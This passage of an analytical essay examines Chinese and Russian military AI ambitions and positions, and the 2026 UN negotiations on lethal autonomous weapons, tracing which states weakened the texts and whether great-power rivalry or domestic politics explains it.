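Rivalry with the United States clearly influences what China tries to buy. Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for ways to detect American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. One unit wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to predict political unrest from news and social media, or to make deepfakes for psychological warfare. A request shows only what an army wants, and even a contract award shows only what it has agreed to buy, not that the product works.

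Most of the budgets were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues conclude that many of the projects were prototypes or trial purchases for which the PLA probably had low expectations. They found no requests for major weapons systems, which the PLA presumably buys in secret. They also left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later studies, so their evidence covers decision support better than autonomous weapons.

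Contract awards are slightly stronger evidence. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) draws on 2,857 AI-related award notices that CSET researchers collected from the same two years. It examines how the PLA uses civilian technology to try to outmatch its rivals. Civilian AI models have since become part of this effort. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for a system that would use a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to command an "unmanned cluster", or group of uncrewed vehicles. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which American export controls barred it from buying. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that public documents can't show how widely the PLA uses the models or the chips.

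In September 2025 the PLA paraded uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A parade can't show what software a vehicle runs. The public evidence shows that the PLA is experimenting widely, but not that its units already have AI weapons that choose their own targets.

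### The obstacles Chinese authors report

Chinese specialists are less confident than the official slogans suggest. Bresnick read 130 articles on military AI published in Chinese journals between 2020 and 2022, and 59 discussed obstacles. Most of the writers thought the United States was ahead. Researchers at a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote that military AI in China was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an exaggeration.

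Authors often complained about the PLA's data. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy explained that the PLA still records some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it. Branches of the military struggle to share data, and exercises are a poor substitute for the combat experience China lacks. Others worried that sensors can't reliably distinguish military from civilian ships in crowded waters, and that radio links are too slow for drone video. Several doubted that they could trust systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

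Some of this is out of date, because the articles came out before DeepSeek's best-known models. A PLA unit can now ask for a capable language model without training one, but a language model does not provide recordings of real battles or better sonar.

The authors also thought the PLA's technical standards and its testing of new systems were inadequate. A badly tested PLA weapon would not, then, prove that the PLA had sacrificed safety to catch up with the United States. The PLA may not know how to test such a weapon well, or may never have had a demanding rule to drop. Deadlines of three to six months would be worrying for a finished weapon, but they are normal for a software prototype.

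Human control may face a different problem in China. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA wants decision-support systems partly to compensate for weaknesses it sees in its officers. Bresnick suggests in *China bets big on military AI* that centralized command could keep the PLA from using them well. An officer whose superiors trust the software more than they trust him is in a poor position to overrule it, even if the rules allow it. This pressure would come from the Party's relations with its army and would exist even without an American rival.

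### Five criteria for an unacceptable weapon

While the PLA was looking for ways to use AI, Chinese diplomats were proposing to limit it. In December 2021 Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, presented a position paper on military AI to the parties to the CCW. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from the American research organization CNA, describes the paper as China's first on the subject. In it, China called for an effective system of governance but did not say whether it would build autonomous weapons. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) calls the paper "gibberish".

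China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) is much more specific. It says states should ban unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate acceptable ones, and it lists five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. The table applies these characteristics to the officer's vehicle-hunting drone near the village and to an old landmine that goes off when anyone steps on it.

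| Characteristic | The drone | The landmine |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality: it carries enough explosive to kill | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control during the entire task | Yes, if launching it doesn't count | Yes, if laying it doesn't count |
| No termination: nobody can stop it once it has started | No, while the operator can recall it | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it looks for certain vehicles | Yes |
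| Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No | No |

If the enemy jams the drone's radio, the operator can no longer recall it, and the drone then has three of the five characteristics. The mine has four. The paper proposes a ban on weapons "with all of the five characteristics", so the ban would cover neither the drone nor the mine.

To qualify, the drone would also have to attack whatever it found and teach itself abilities its makers never expected. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and an army would have little use for a drone that might attack the soldiers who launched it. China suggests the ban on blinding lasers as a model, but that ban required armies to give up a weapon some of them might have wanted.

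The definition of acceptable weapons, by contrast, is strict: they must always remain under human control, comply with humanitarian law, and allow people to suspend them "at any time". Taken literally, that would rule out a drone that carries on after jamming cuts its radio link. Such a drone is therefore neither acceptable nor unacceptable, and the paper doesn't explain what states should do about it. The proposal also lets each country choose its own measures for acceptable weapons, which would make the stricter standards voluntary. The binding ban would cover almost no weapons.

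### Sincerity, prestige or a limit on others

Some of the evidence suggests that China sincerely wants rules. Most of the authors Bresnick cites feared that new technologies would encourage pre-emptive strikes and arms races and make escalation harder to control. Some also feared losing control of AI systems. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for all weapons to be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". The Communist Party has its own reasons to dislike weapons that nobody controls, because it insists on commanding the army. Beijing may sincerely want to ban weapons that nobody can stop while keeping every other kind.

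China also gains diplomatically from supporting a ban, and it gives up very little because it doesn't want the weapons the ban would cover. Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* notes that the white paper presents the country as a defender of multilateralism, and much of the white paper is aimed at winning over developing countries. When the Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had weakened the text in Geneva, China's state news agency, Xinhua, repeated the story in Tan Jingjing's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026) without mentioning China's own position in the talks.

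The suspicion that China wants to restrain others has some precedent. China and Russia have proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space, where the United States has important advantages. The draft doesn't ban ground-based missiles that can destroy satellites, and China tested one in 2007. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. That position would suit China because it has large drone factories.

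However, its definition of unacceptable weapons is too narrow to restrain anyone. The United States could accept the ban without cancelling any programmes, since Directive 3000.09 would hardly permit a weapon that attacks regardless of its target. The white paper focuses more on resisting American restrictions. It objects to "deliberately created sci-tech barriers", which presumably include export controls on chips, and to rules made by "certain country blocs".

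China probably made the proposal mainly for diplomatic gain, but also out of some real concern about losing control. The ICRC's proposal to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians would be a better test of China's sincerity, because accepting it would mean giving up something useful. China abstained in the 2023 vote even though the resolution was non-binding, which is not encouraging.

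### What China keeps secret

The rivalry does not seem to have narrowed China's definition of autonomous weapons. China had already listed the five features in 2018, according to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, and they were practically the same in August 2022, even though relations with Washington had deteriorated badly in between. In 2016, *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* argued that states needed to agree on a definition before they could discuss anything else.

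China may have retreated more quietly since then. Neither the white paper's section on military AI nor a working paper that China (2025) submitted to the CCW in the same month repeats the 2022 proposal for a legal instrument against unacceptable weapons. In the working paper, China supports a balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns" and wants the GGE to continue its discussions. Both documents are general, so the omission may not mean that China has dropped the proposal. If it has, the loss is small, because the proposed ban would have changed little.

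Even less is known about the rules for Chinese troops. China has to review new weapons under Additional Protocol I, and it says in its white paper that its forces strengthen education in AI ethics. But the paper only "highlights the necessity to establish" a system of quality control and risk response, which suggests that at least part of that system did not yet exist in late 2025. China has published nothing like Directive 3000.09. Writing about China's nuclear arsenal in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) says that readers hoping for more transparency may be disappointed. Outsiders don't know who must approve an autonomous weapon, what tests it has to pass, whether anyone has ever waived those tests, or whether the PLA has recently relaxed or tightened its safeguards.

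### Russia's ambitions

In September 2017 President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Foreign Policy Research Institute (2022) observes that analysts often quote these words to explain Russia's AI weapons as part of a global race with the United States and China. The remark is weak evidence for that explanation, because Putin was speaking at an event for the start of the school year and did not announce a programme or reject any rule. He also said that no country should monopolize AI.

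Later statements are closer to policy. Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019, but its stated aim was a significant share of the world market, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Capitalizes on Development of Artificial Intelligence in its Military Strategy*. In 2020 Putin presented military AI as a way to counter the advantages of the United States and NATO. By November 2021 he was giving AI "top priority" in creating future weapons, the state news agency TASS reported in *Artificial intelligence may cause breakthrough to improve weapons' parameters*. The armaments programme for 2027 to 2036 is supposed to use AI widely, from nuclear forces to drones, according to TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems*.

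Russia wants AI for a somewhat different reason than the United States. *Advanced military technology in Russia* (Bendett et al., 2021) describes Russia as seeking asymmetric capabilities, meaning cheaper ways to offset the strengths of more advanced adversaries, chiefly the United States and NATO. A state in that position has a strong motive to protect a technology that might make up for its weaknesses, and would have had that motive before any AI weapon worked.

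Russia lacks the means to match its aims for military AI. The Defence Ministry is unlikely to develop AI weapons effectively by itself because the best graduates avoid its research institutes, according to Defense News' *Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push* (2024). Officials have therefore relied on state-owned industry. For example, a subsidiary of the Rostec conglomerate opened a laboratory in 2022 to study AI in radio communications. But CNAS (2024) finds that the government keeps putting money and people into AI despite its troubles at home and in Ukraine.

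### Autonomy at the front

Russia's Defence Ministry set up an AI department shortly before the full-scale war or during its first months. The department's head, Vasily Yelistratov, said in August 2022 that it was using experience from Ukraine to make weapons "more efficient and smarter" (TASS, 2022). Three days later, TASS quoted him as saying that AI "is present in all weapons", especially high-precision ones (*Russian defense ministry introducing AI technologies in army*, 2022). That can be true only if AI includes almost any guidance software, so his statement is not evidence of how many weapons choose their own targets.

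In 2025 Russia formed the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drones, a year after Ukraine created a force with the same name. The new branch shows how important drones have become to the Russian army, but people still pilot most drones at the front. The clearest example is Russia's fibre-optic drones, which avoid jamming while a person still chooses the target.

Other Russian drones appear to go further. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a model called the V2U, which it said could search for targets and select them without an operator. Ukraine has an interest in publicizing such weapons, and examining a captured drone can show what its computer is able to do but not how Russian crews have been using it. A crew might fly it by radio and let the software take over only for the last few hundred metres, or might launch it towards a town and leave it to find a target.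 The difference matters a great deal for the safety of civilians, but it might not matter under the GGE's wording of September 2026, which depends on what a system is capable of.

The war therefore suggests only that Russian forces want autonomy where it helps a drone survive jamming, and use pilots where a pilot can still do the job. Outsiders don't know whether a commander had to break or change a rule to use a drone like the V2U.

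### One refusal and several reasons

Russia has opposed new law on autonomous weapons for about ten years, but its main reason has changed. In April 2016 it called more formal talks "premature" because states could not agree on what they were talking about, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty. In November 2017 it said the main problem was a "lack of working samples", Defense One reported. In 2018 it complained that the discussions were speculative and "divorced from reality" because no such weapons were in operation (Russian Federation, 2018).

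Russia did not become more willing to negotiate as working autonomous weapons appeared, which suggests that their absence had not been the real obstacle. In its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (September 2021), Russia opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium, now arguing that existing law was enough and that "hasty decisions" could hinder technological progress. In November 2026 it was still among the large arms producers opposing binding limits, according to Kommersant's *Переговоры ООН по автономному оружию завершились без обязывающих ограничений* (2026).

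Russia's refusal therefore predates the full-scale war in Ukraine, the American chip controls and most of the drones. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014 and was under Western sanctions in 2016, so an earlier stage of the rivalry may have contributed to the refusal. But Russia had no position more open to regulation for the later stages to displace.

The war and the rivalry seem to have changed how Russia explains its position. In its 2021 paper, Russia objected to dividing weapons into "good" and "bad" ones according to the preferences of "certain States". In 2025 it blamed "Western States" by name for promoting the concept of responsible military AI, which it said rested on criteria unknown to international law. It called the summits on the subject "destructive" because they excluded major developers of AI weapons, including Russia.

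This distrust is partly reasonable. Diplomats who write rules without Russia are unlikely to protect its interests, and a word like "responsible" could let them criticize Russian weapons while excusing their own similar ones. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian Foreign Ministry's diplomatic academy makes a related argument in Lenta.ru's *Переговоры по урегулированию ИИ в военной сфере* (2026). He says Russia and the United States were trying to bring the Geneva text into line with humanitarian law, and asks how anyone could turn human dignity into specific treaty provisions.

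But Russia also rejects terms that it uses itself. In its 2025 submission, it objects to "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability", calling them political categories with no general relation to law. The same document lists increased reliability as a way to exercise human control. In 2021 Russia wrote that limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area could make it more predictable and help it comply with the law, which is close to what the ICRC argues. Russia evidently sees some value in these limits but doesn't want other states to decide how strict they must be.

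Russia's definition would also keep most weapons out of any treaty. In 2024 it proposed to define a lethal autonomous weapon as a fully autonomous unmanned device "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any involvement of the operator. The drone near the village destroys itself when it hits a vehicle, so Russia could call it ordnance. Russia could also argue that the officer who chose the area and the target profile was involved. China's definition excludes the same drone for a different reason.

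### Russian rules that nobody outside can read

Russia says it already has its own rules. According to its 2025 submission, in 2022 it adopted a "Concept of Activities" for its armed forces in the development and use of AI weapons. Russia adds that federal and departmental legal instruments contain the norms of humanitarian law, and that all categories of military personnel learn about these norms in training. The submission doesn't quote the concept, so outsiders can learn little about it beyond its title. It might require careful approval of every autonomous weapon, or it might mostly call for building more of them. Outsiders also don't know what the concept replaced, so the test of loss can't be applied.

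The submission explains what Russia means by human control. A weapon's control system should allow "a human operator or the upper-level control system" to intervene to change the weapon's behaviour or switch it off. That wording doesn't require the upper-level system to include a person. A computer that directs a swarm and can recall any of its drones might meet Russia's standard by itself, although the document also says that people remain responsible for their decisions to use force.

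Russia made one of its most candid statements on military AI at a UN debate in May 2023. A Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations considered human control the priority but said that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different", as Volpi Hiebert recounts.

### American advances as a reason to refuse limits

In their papers for the UN, China and Russia both appeal to countries' legitimate defence. China writes that general prohibitions could undermine this, and Russia also cites existing law and its distrust of Western terms. Neither argues that it can't accept limits while the United States is pulling ahead, as one might expect if the rivalry explained their resistance to strict rules.

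On subjects other than AI, China does blame the United States for its military choices. The white paper accuses "a certain country" of pursuing absolute security through the Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, and promises to counter threats to China's core interests. Its section on military AI is much milder. It says that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", and that it develops military AI according to its own needs and worldwide trends. The reference to worldwide trends leaves China plenty of room to respond to the United States, since those trends include what the Pentagon buys.

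American advances appear instead in the two countries' reasons for building weapons. Chinese strategists want to overtake the United States, PLA units ask for software to find American submarines, and Putin wanted AI to offset American and NATO advantages. The rivalry clearly encourages both countries to build military AI, and it very likely affects the limits they will accept. But no public Chinese or Russian document links the rivalry to those limits, whereas Hegseth's strategy says that moving too slowly is more dangerous than imperfect alignment.

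It is easier to find evidence of the United States weakening a rule to gain an advantage, because Washington publishes its strategies and its courts release officials' memos. A similar memo by a Chinese or Russian general would be classified, so the lack of public examples doesn't show that the United States is the only one of the three to put advantage ahead of rules.

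## Who weakened the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and why?

American and Russian diplomats did the most to weaken the talks in 2026, but both governments had opposed a treaty years earlier, as had several countries outside the rivalry between the United States, China and Russia. Governments can keep their own military rules secret, but in Geneva these three have to respond to the same draft in the same week. Diplomats talk to journalists afterwards, so outsiders have a fair idea of who wanted which words removed.

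### From 2013 to the guiding principles

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began informal discussions in 2014, a year after the UN rapporteur called for a moratorium, and the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles are not legally binding and mostly repeat existing duties, so the United States, China and Russia could all accept them.

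In December 2021, at one of the review conferences they hold about every five years, the parties faced the harder choice of whether to negotiate a ban, which many countries wanted. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) lists the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the opponents, and the conference ended without an agreement to negotiate one. Joe Biden was president, Russia had not yet launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Washington had not imposed its broad controls on chip exports to China. The list is therefore a useful baseline for judging what the rivalry has changed since.

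Pressure for a treaty grew after that. Seventy states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the UN in 2022. In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument" (Stop Killer Robots, 2023). The CCW's parties responded a month later with a much weaker plan. They asked the GGE to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding.

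### Four votes in New York

Austria and other supporters of a treaty also took the subject to the First Committee, where no state has a veto. The table shows the committee's votes on its yearly resolution on autonomous weapons. A dash marks an unconfirmed figure or vote.

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | In favour | Abstained | Against |
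| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | In favour | Abstained in the later plenary vote | Against |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Apparently against | — | Apparently against |
| 2026 | 163 | — | — | — | — | — |

The 2024 totals come from the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*. The totals for the next two years come from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

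The full General Assembly votes again in December, with different totals. It adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The majority changed little across the four years. Support seems to dip in the committee in 2025, but eight fewer countries voted there than in 2024, and most of the missing support had returned by the plenary vote less than a month later.

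The important change was probably in the US position. The United States supported the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, and was apparently one of the five countries that voted against it in 2025. Its reversal on a separate resolution, about military AI in general, is better documented. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States supported that resolution in 2024 and opposed it in 2025, saying that it "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" of global governance. The same objection could explain its vote on autonomous weapons, though this is an inference.

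The change of president in January 2025 is a simpler explanation for the American switch than the wording of the resolution, which does not explain it very well. In 2023 the American delegate had objected to any process that would compete with the GGE. The United States still supported the 2024 resolution, even though it set up two days of consultations in New York, open to all UN members, which looks a little like such a process. The 2025 resolution did not order any more consultations. It supported the GGE and, as Stop Killer Robots complained, only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges". The United States may have disliked its request that the CCW's parties finish their work "with a view to future negotiation", but the 2024 text had already noted the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty.

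Before the vote, a small number of "highly-militarised states" also demanded changes that greatly reduced the scope of the General Assembly resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots, which did not name them (*161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). Some countries that voted for the final text may therefore have helped to weaken it, so a vote in favour is only modest evidence that a government wants rules.

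Russia objected partly to the choice of forum. In 2023 its delegate said that the resolution sought to undermine the GGE. In 2024 Russia again accused the sponsors of an "unacceptable goal", according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). It voted against ten paragraphs of the 2024 resolution individually and against the resolution as a whole. Russia can block every decision in Geneva, which gives it a reason to keep the subject there.

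The abstentions are more surprising. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the 15 countries that abstained in the plenary in 2024. They include China, India, Israel, Iran and Türkiye, but also Ukraine, Poland, Romania, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The last six feel threatened by Russia, and Ukraine was already relying on drones to resist it. They evidently hesitated to support even a non-binding text about a weapon they might need.

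India was the most hostile of the countries outside the three-way contest. According to the United Nations, in 2023 it was the only country to vote against a paragraph affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons and another expressing concern about an arms race, neither of which even Russia voted against. A year later India softened its overall vote to an abstention.

### What the September text lost

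The GGE held the last session of its three-year mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026, after its members had spent years arguing over single words. In 2025, for instance, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal" in the description of the weapons, pointing out that the word is in the group's mandate and title, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. They succeeded, since the September 2026 wording covers only attacks that result in loss of life.

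On the last scheduled day, diplomats doubted that the group would agree on anything because of American and Russian opposition (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Reuters). The group did reach a consensus, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the group, announced it on 5 September and called it an important step.

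Three weeks later the Washington Post described what had been given up to reach the consensus, citing documents and three people familiar with the closed meeting. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, summarizes the Post's account. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had.

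The two delegations removed requirements that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack. They also removed a provision on taking ethical considerations into account. Human Rights Watch separately found that the final report no longer mentioned the design and development of the weapons, or explainability and traceability, which help investigators find out why a system chose a target and who was responsible. The report also refers only to humanitarian law, while the draft had referred to international law generally. This leaves out human rights law, which matters when police or border guards use such weapons.

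Most of these provisions resembled what Directive 3000.09 had required of American forces since 2023, including the reliability and traceability in the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 had kept the reliability requirement. Several of the standards that American diplomats helped delete from a UN document therefore still applied to American forces.

Human review of targets is the exception. The directive does not require a person to check each target, so an American delegation would probably have resisted that provision in 2023 too.

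Washington seems more likely to have objected to other governments deciding what "reliable" means than to have wanted unreliable weapons, since a weapon that fails harms the army using it. The Pentagon can change its own directive, but wording in a UN document can become the basis for a treaty, and foreign lawyers may one day use it to judge an American strike. Russia had already rejected such terms as political in 2025. The Post's account, as IANS relays it, attributes the deletions to both delegations together, so it is unclear whether Washington asked for all of them or merely accepted some that Russia requested. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions.

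The deletions were only a partial loss for regulation. The deleted provisions had wide support among other governments and were in a draft that the group was about to adopt. But the document is not binding, and neither the United States nor Russia had ever accepted the deleted words, so they were unlikely to survive in a forum that decides by consensus. The United States also made a concession. It had refused the term "human control" in March, but the final text says that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

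### Five days in November

The CCW's parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference, which was to decide what to do with the GGE's work. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres urged them in a video message to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The ICRC had asked for binding rules within a year, and Pope Leo supported the appeal.

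Most governments supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen would have preferred to finish in one year, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on Politico and NPR, reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks, and only about optional guidelines. Russia rejected negotiations of any kind.

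The conference did not reach these proposals on the first morning because Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia kept out observers, including the European Union, which is not a party to the convention. The other delegations got round the veto by meeting informally, which allowed the talks to continue but meant that much of the bargaining took place in private.

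Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, JURIST reports. That was a clear majority of the convention's 128 parties, but under the consensus rule a majority could not start negotiations.

The main proposal became weaker almost every time a new version appeared on the screen. The table follows Løvold's account.

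| When | What the GGE would do | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Negotiate, or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" that would mainly codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
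| About 2.00 on Saturday | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3.30 on Saturday | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument |

On Thursday the disputed words were in square brackets, which diplomats use for text that not everyone has accepted. The GGE's task since 2023 had already been to "consider and formulate", so that alternative would have had the group largely repeat three years of work. The term "framework protocol", which appeared on Friday afternoon, puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework to which states add protocols.

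The talks were due to end at six on Friday evening. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) that Russia repeatedly took the floor that day to object and propose small amendments, and that Russian and American delegates gathered around the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, as the deadline approached. Løvold heard that the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations. If that is true, no wording that included a real negotiation could have succeeded that night, whatever the other side conceded.

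Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they were afraid of leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, had said on Friday, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands." Russia still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by half past three. Negotiators announced the deal an hour later.

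The decision gives the GGE a two-year mandate to write an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons under humanitarian law. The group will meet in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend that the parties adopt either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

### How much the decision achieved

Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC said it regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate treaty mandate. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the outcome "an empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years. Løvold thinks Russia and the United States got the process they wanted, with no commitment and the chance for either to veto binding rules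 later. He works for the Lex International Fund and wants states to leave the CCW process, so he has a reason to judge it harshly, but his account of how the text changed matches the news agencies' reports.

Switzerland has a point that the task has changed. Until 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had to formulate elements of an instrument, but now it has to write the instrument. A complete draft would show exactly which sentences each government rejects. The United States also did not get the five years it wanted.

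Even the change of verb may matter less than the critics suggest. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty in 2024. "Elaborate" can therefore mean drafting a treaty, if the governments involved want one. The loss of the word "protocol" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was more serious, because without them the GGE could fulfil its mandate by producing a list of good practices.

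The critics' best argument is that two more years of drafting could produce a good text and still end in a veto in 2028. The GGE can recommend a binding protocol only if every member agrees, and the parties can adopt it only if none of them objects. Russia gave no sign in November that it would accept either step.

### Where China stood

China is mostly absent from the accounts of who weakened the talks. Reuters names the United States, Russia and Israel as big arms producers opposed to binding rules. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye had also resisted such rules. Neither list includes China, and Løvold does not mention it among the countries that weakened the text.

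China is still not a supporter of the treaty. It abstained on the UN resolution in 2023 and in the 2024 plenary, and it joined the United States and Russia in insisting on the word "lethal". The ban it proposed in 2022 would have covered almost no real weapons, and its 2025 working paper did not repeat the proposal. On this record, China accepts talks about a narrow ban but avoids committing itself to a broader one.

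The consensus rule also lets governments stay silent about texts they dislike. Once Russia has objected, another government gains nothing by objecting too, and would share the blame. China may have been content with the proposal for a protocol, or content to let another government block it. It would have to reveal its position only if Russia and the United States dropped their objections.

### What the pattern of opposition fits

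Rivalry could lead both the United States and Russia to oppose binding rules. If each expects the other to cheat, neither wants to be bound, and they will vote the same way. Their shared opposition therefore doesn't rule out rivalry as a motive.

In September, the American delegation helped remove words such as "reliable" and "predictable" from the text for all countries, including Russia and China. Concern about rivals' weapons makes this harder to explain. A government worried mainly about a rival's weapons has some reason to want those words in a document that applies to the rival too, because they give it a standard for criticizing the rival. It gives up little by accepting them, particularly if its own rules already contain the same words.

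The timing also suggests that recent rivalry didn't create the opposition to a treaty. The three big arms producers that Reuters named in November 2026 had already opposed one in 2021, as had the United Kingdom. Russia's refusal goes back to 2016. The war in Ukraine, the chip controls and the drone build-up came after 2021, so they may have hardened some positions but can't have caused the original refusals.

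A shared wish for freedom of action fits the list of opponents better than competition for the lead in military AI. Israel, India, Türkiye, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom are not competing for that lead, but they have capable armed forces or large arms industries and would lose some freedom under strict rules. Israel resisted during both the Biden and Trump administrations. India voted against the 2023 resolution while the United States voted for it, so it was not following Washington.

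Some of these cases are less independent than they look. The United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea are American allies and may have wanted to protect American weapons as much as their own. Japan and South Korea also depend on American forces to deter China and North Korea. Nearly all the other countries have local enemies. Israel was fighting several of its neighbours, and India has disputed borders with China and Pakistan. Competition between states may therefore explain much of the opposition, even if it is not competition among the United States, China and Russia.

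But having an enemy does not always turn a government against a treaty. Pakistan has fought India repeatedly, and it supports binding rules. At the conference it told delegates that their decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Pakistan may expect autonomous weapons to help India more than itself, in which case the rivalry gives it a reason to want rules. Ukraine abstained in 2024, as did Russia's neighbours on the Baltic, presumably because they hoped such weapons would help them against a larger army. A government's position seems to depend most on whether it thinks the weapons will help it more than they help its enemies.

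Almost any refusal can be explained as a government wanting to keep its freedom of action, which weakens the explanation. But it does predict that the states with something to lose will refuse, in good times as well as bad. The record since 2016 fits both predictions fairly well.

Domestic politics explains what the other two causes do not. The United States opposed a treaty under both Biden and Trump, but other parts of its policy changed even though its rivals were the same. Under Biden, it voted for the General Assembly's non-binding resolutions and launched its own political declaration. Under Trump, it apparently turned against the resolutions and helped remove ethics from the GGE's report. Volpi Hiebert connects the weaker guardrails with the attitude that Hegseth, the defense secretary, summed up in September 2025 as "Maximum lethality, not tepid legality". That slogan is about legal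 restraint more than China, and an official who thinks legal caution makes soldiers weak would dislike a UN text on ethics whoever the enemy was.

Even if the United States had agreed in November to a protocol by 2028, the conference would probably have ended with much the same decision, because Russia still had a veto and, by Løvold's account, no instructions to negotiate. If Russia alone had given way, the United States would still have blocked a treaty by proposing five years of talks on optional guidelines. Since either country's refusal was enough to stop a treaty, better relations between Washington and Beijing could not have rescued it unless Russia also changed its position.

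The November outcome is therefore weak evidence that competition displaced regulation, because the conference had never had the consent it needed to start negotiating a treaty. The September deletions and the loss of American votes did set regulation back, but they follow the change of president more closely than any known step by China or Russia. Internal delegation papers could change this judgement. For example, if they showed that American negotiators were told to remove "reliable" because China was ahead in some class of drone, the rivalry would have directly caused that deletion.

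### A treaty outside the CCW

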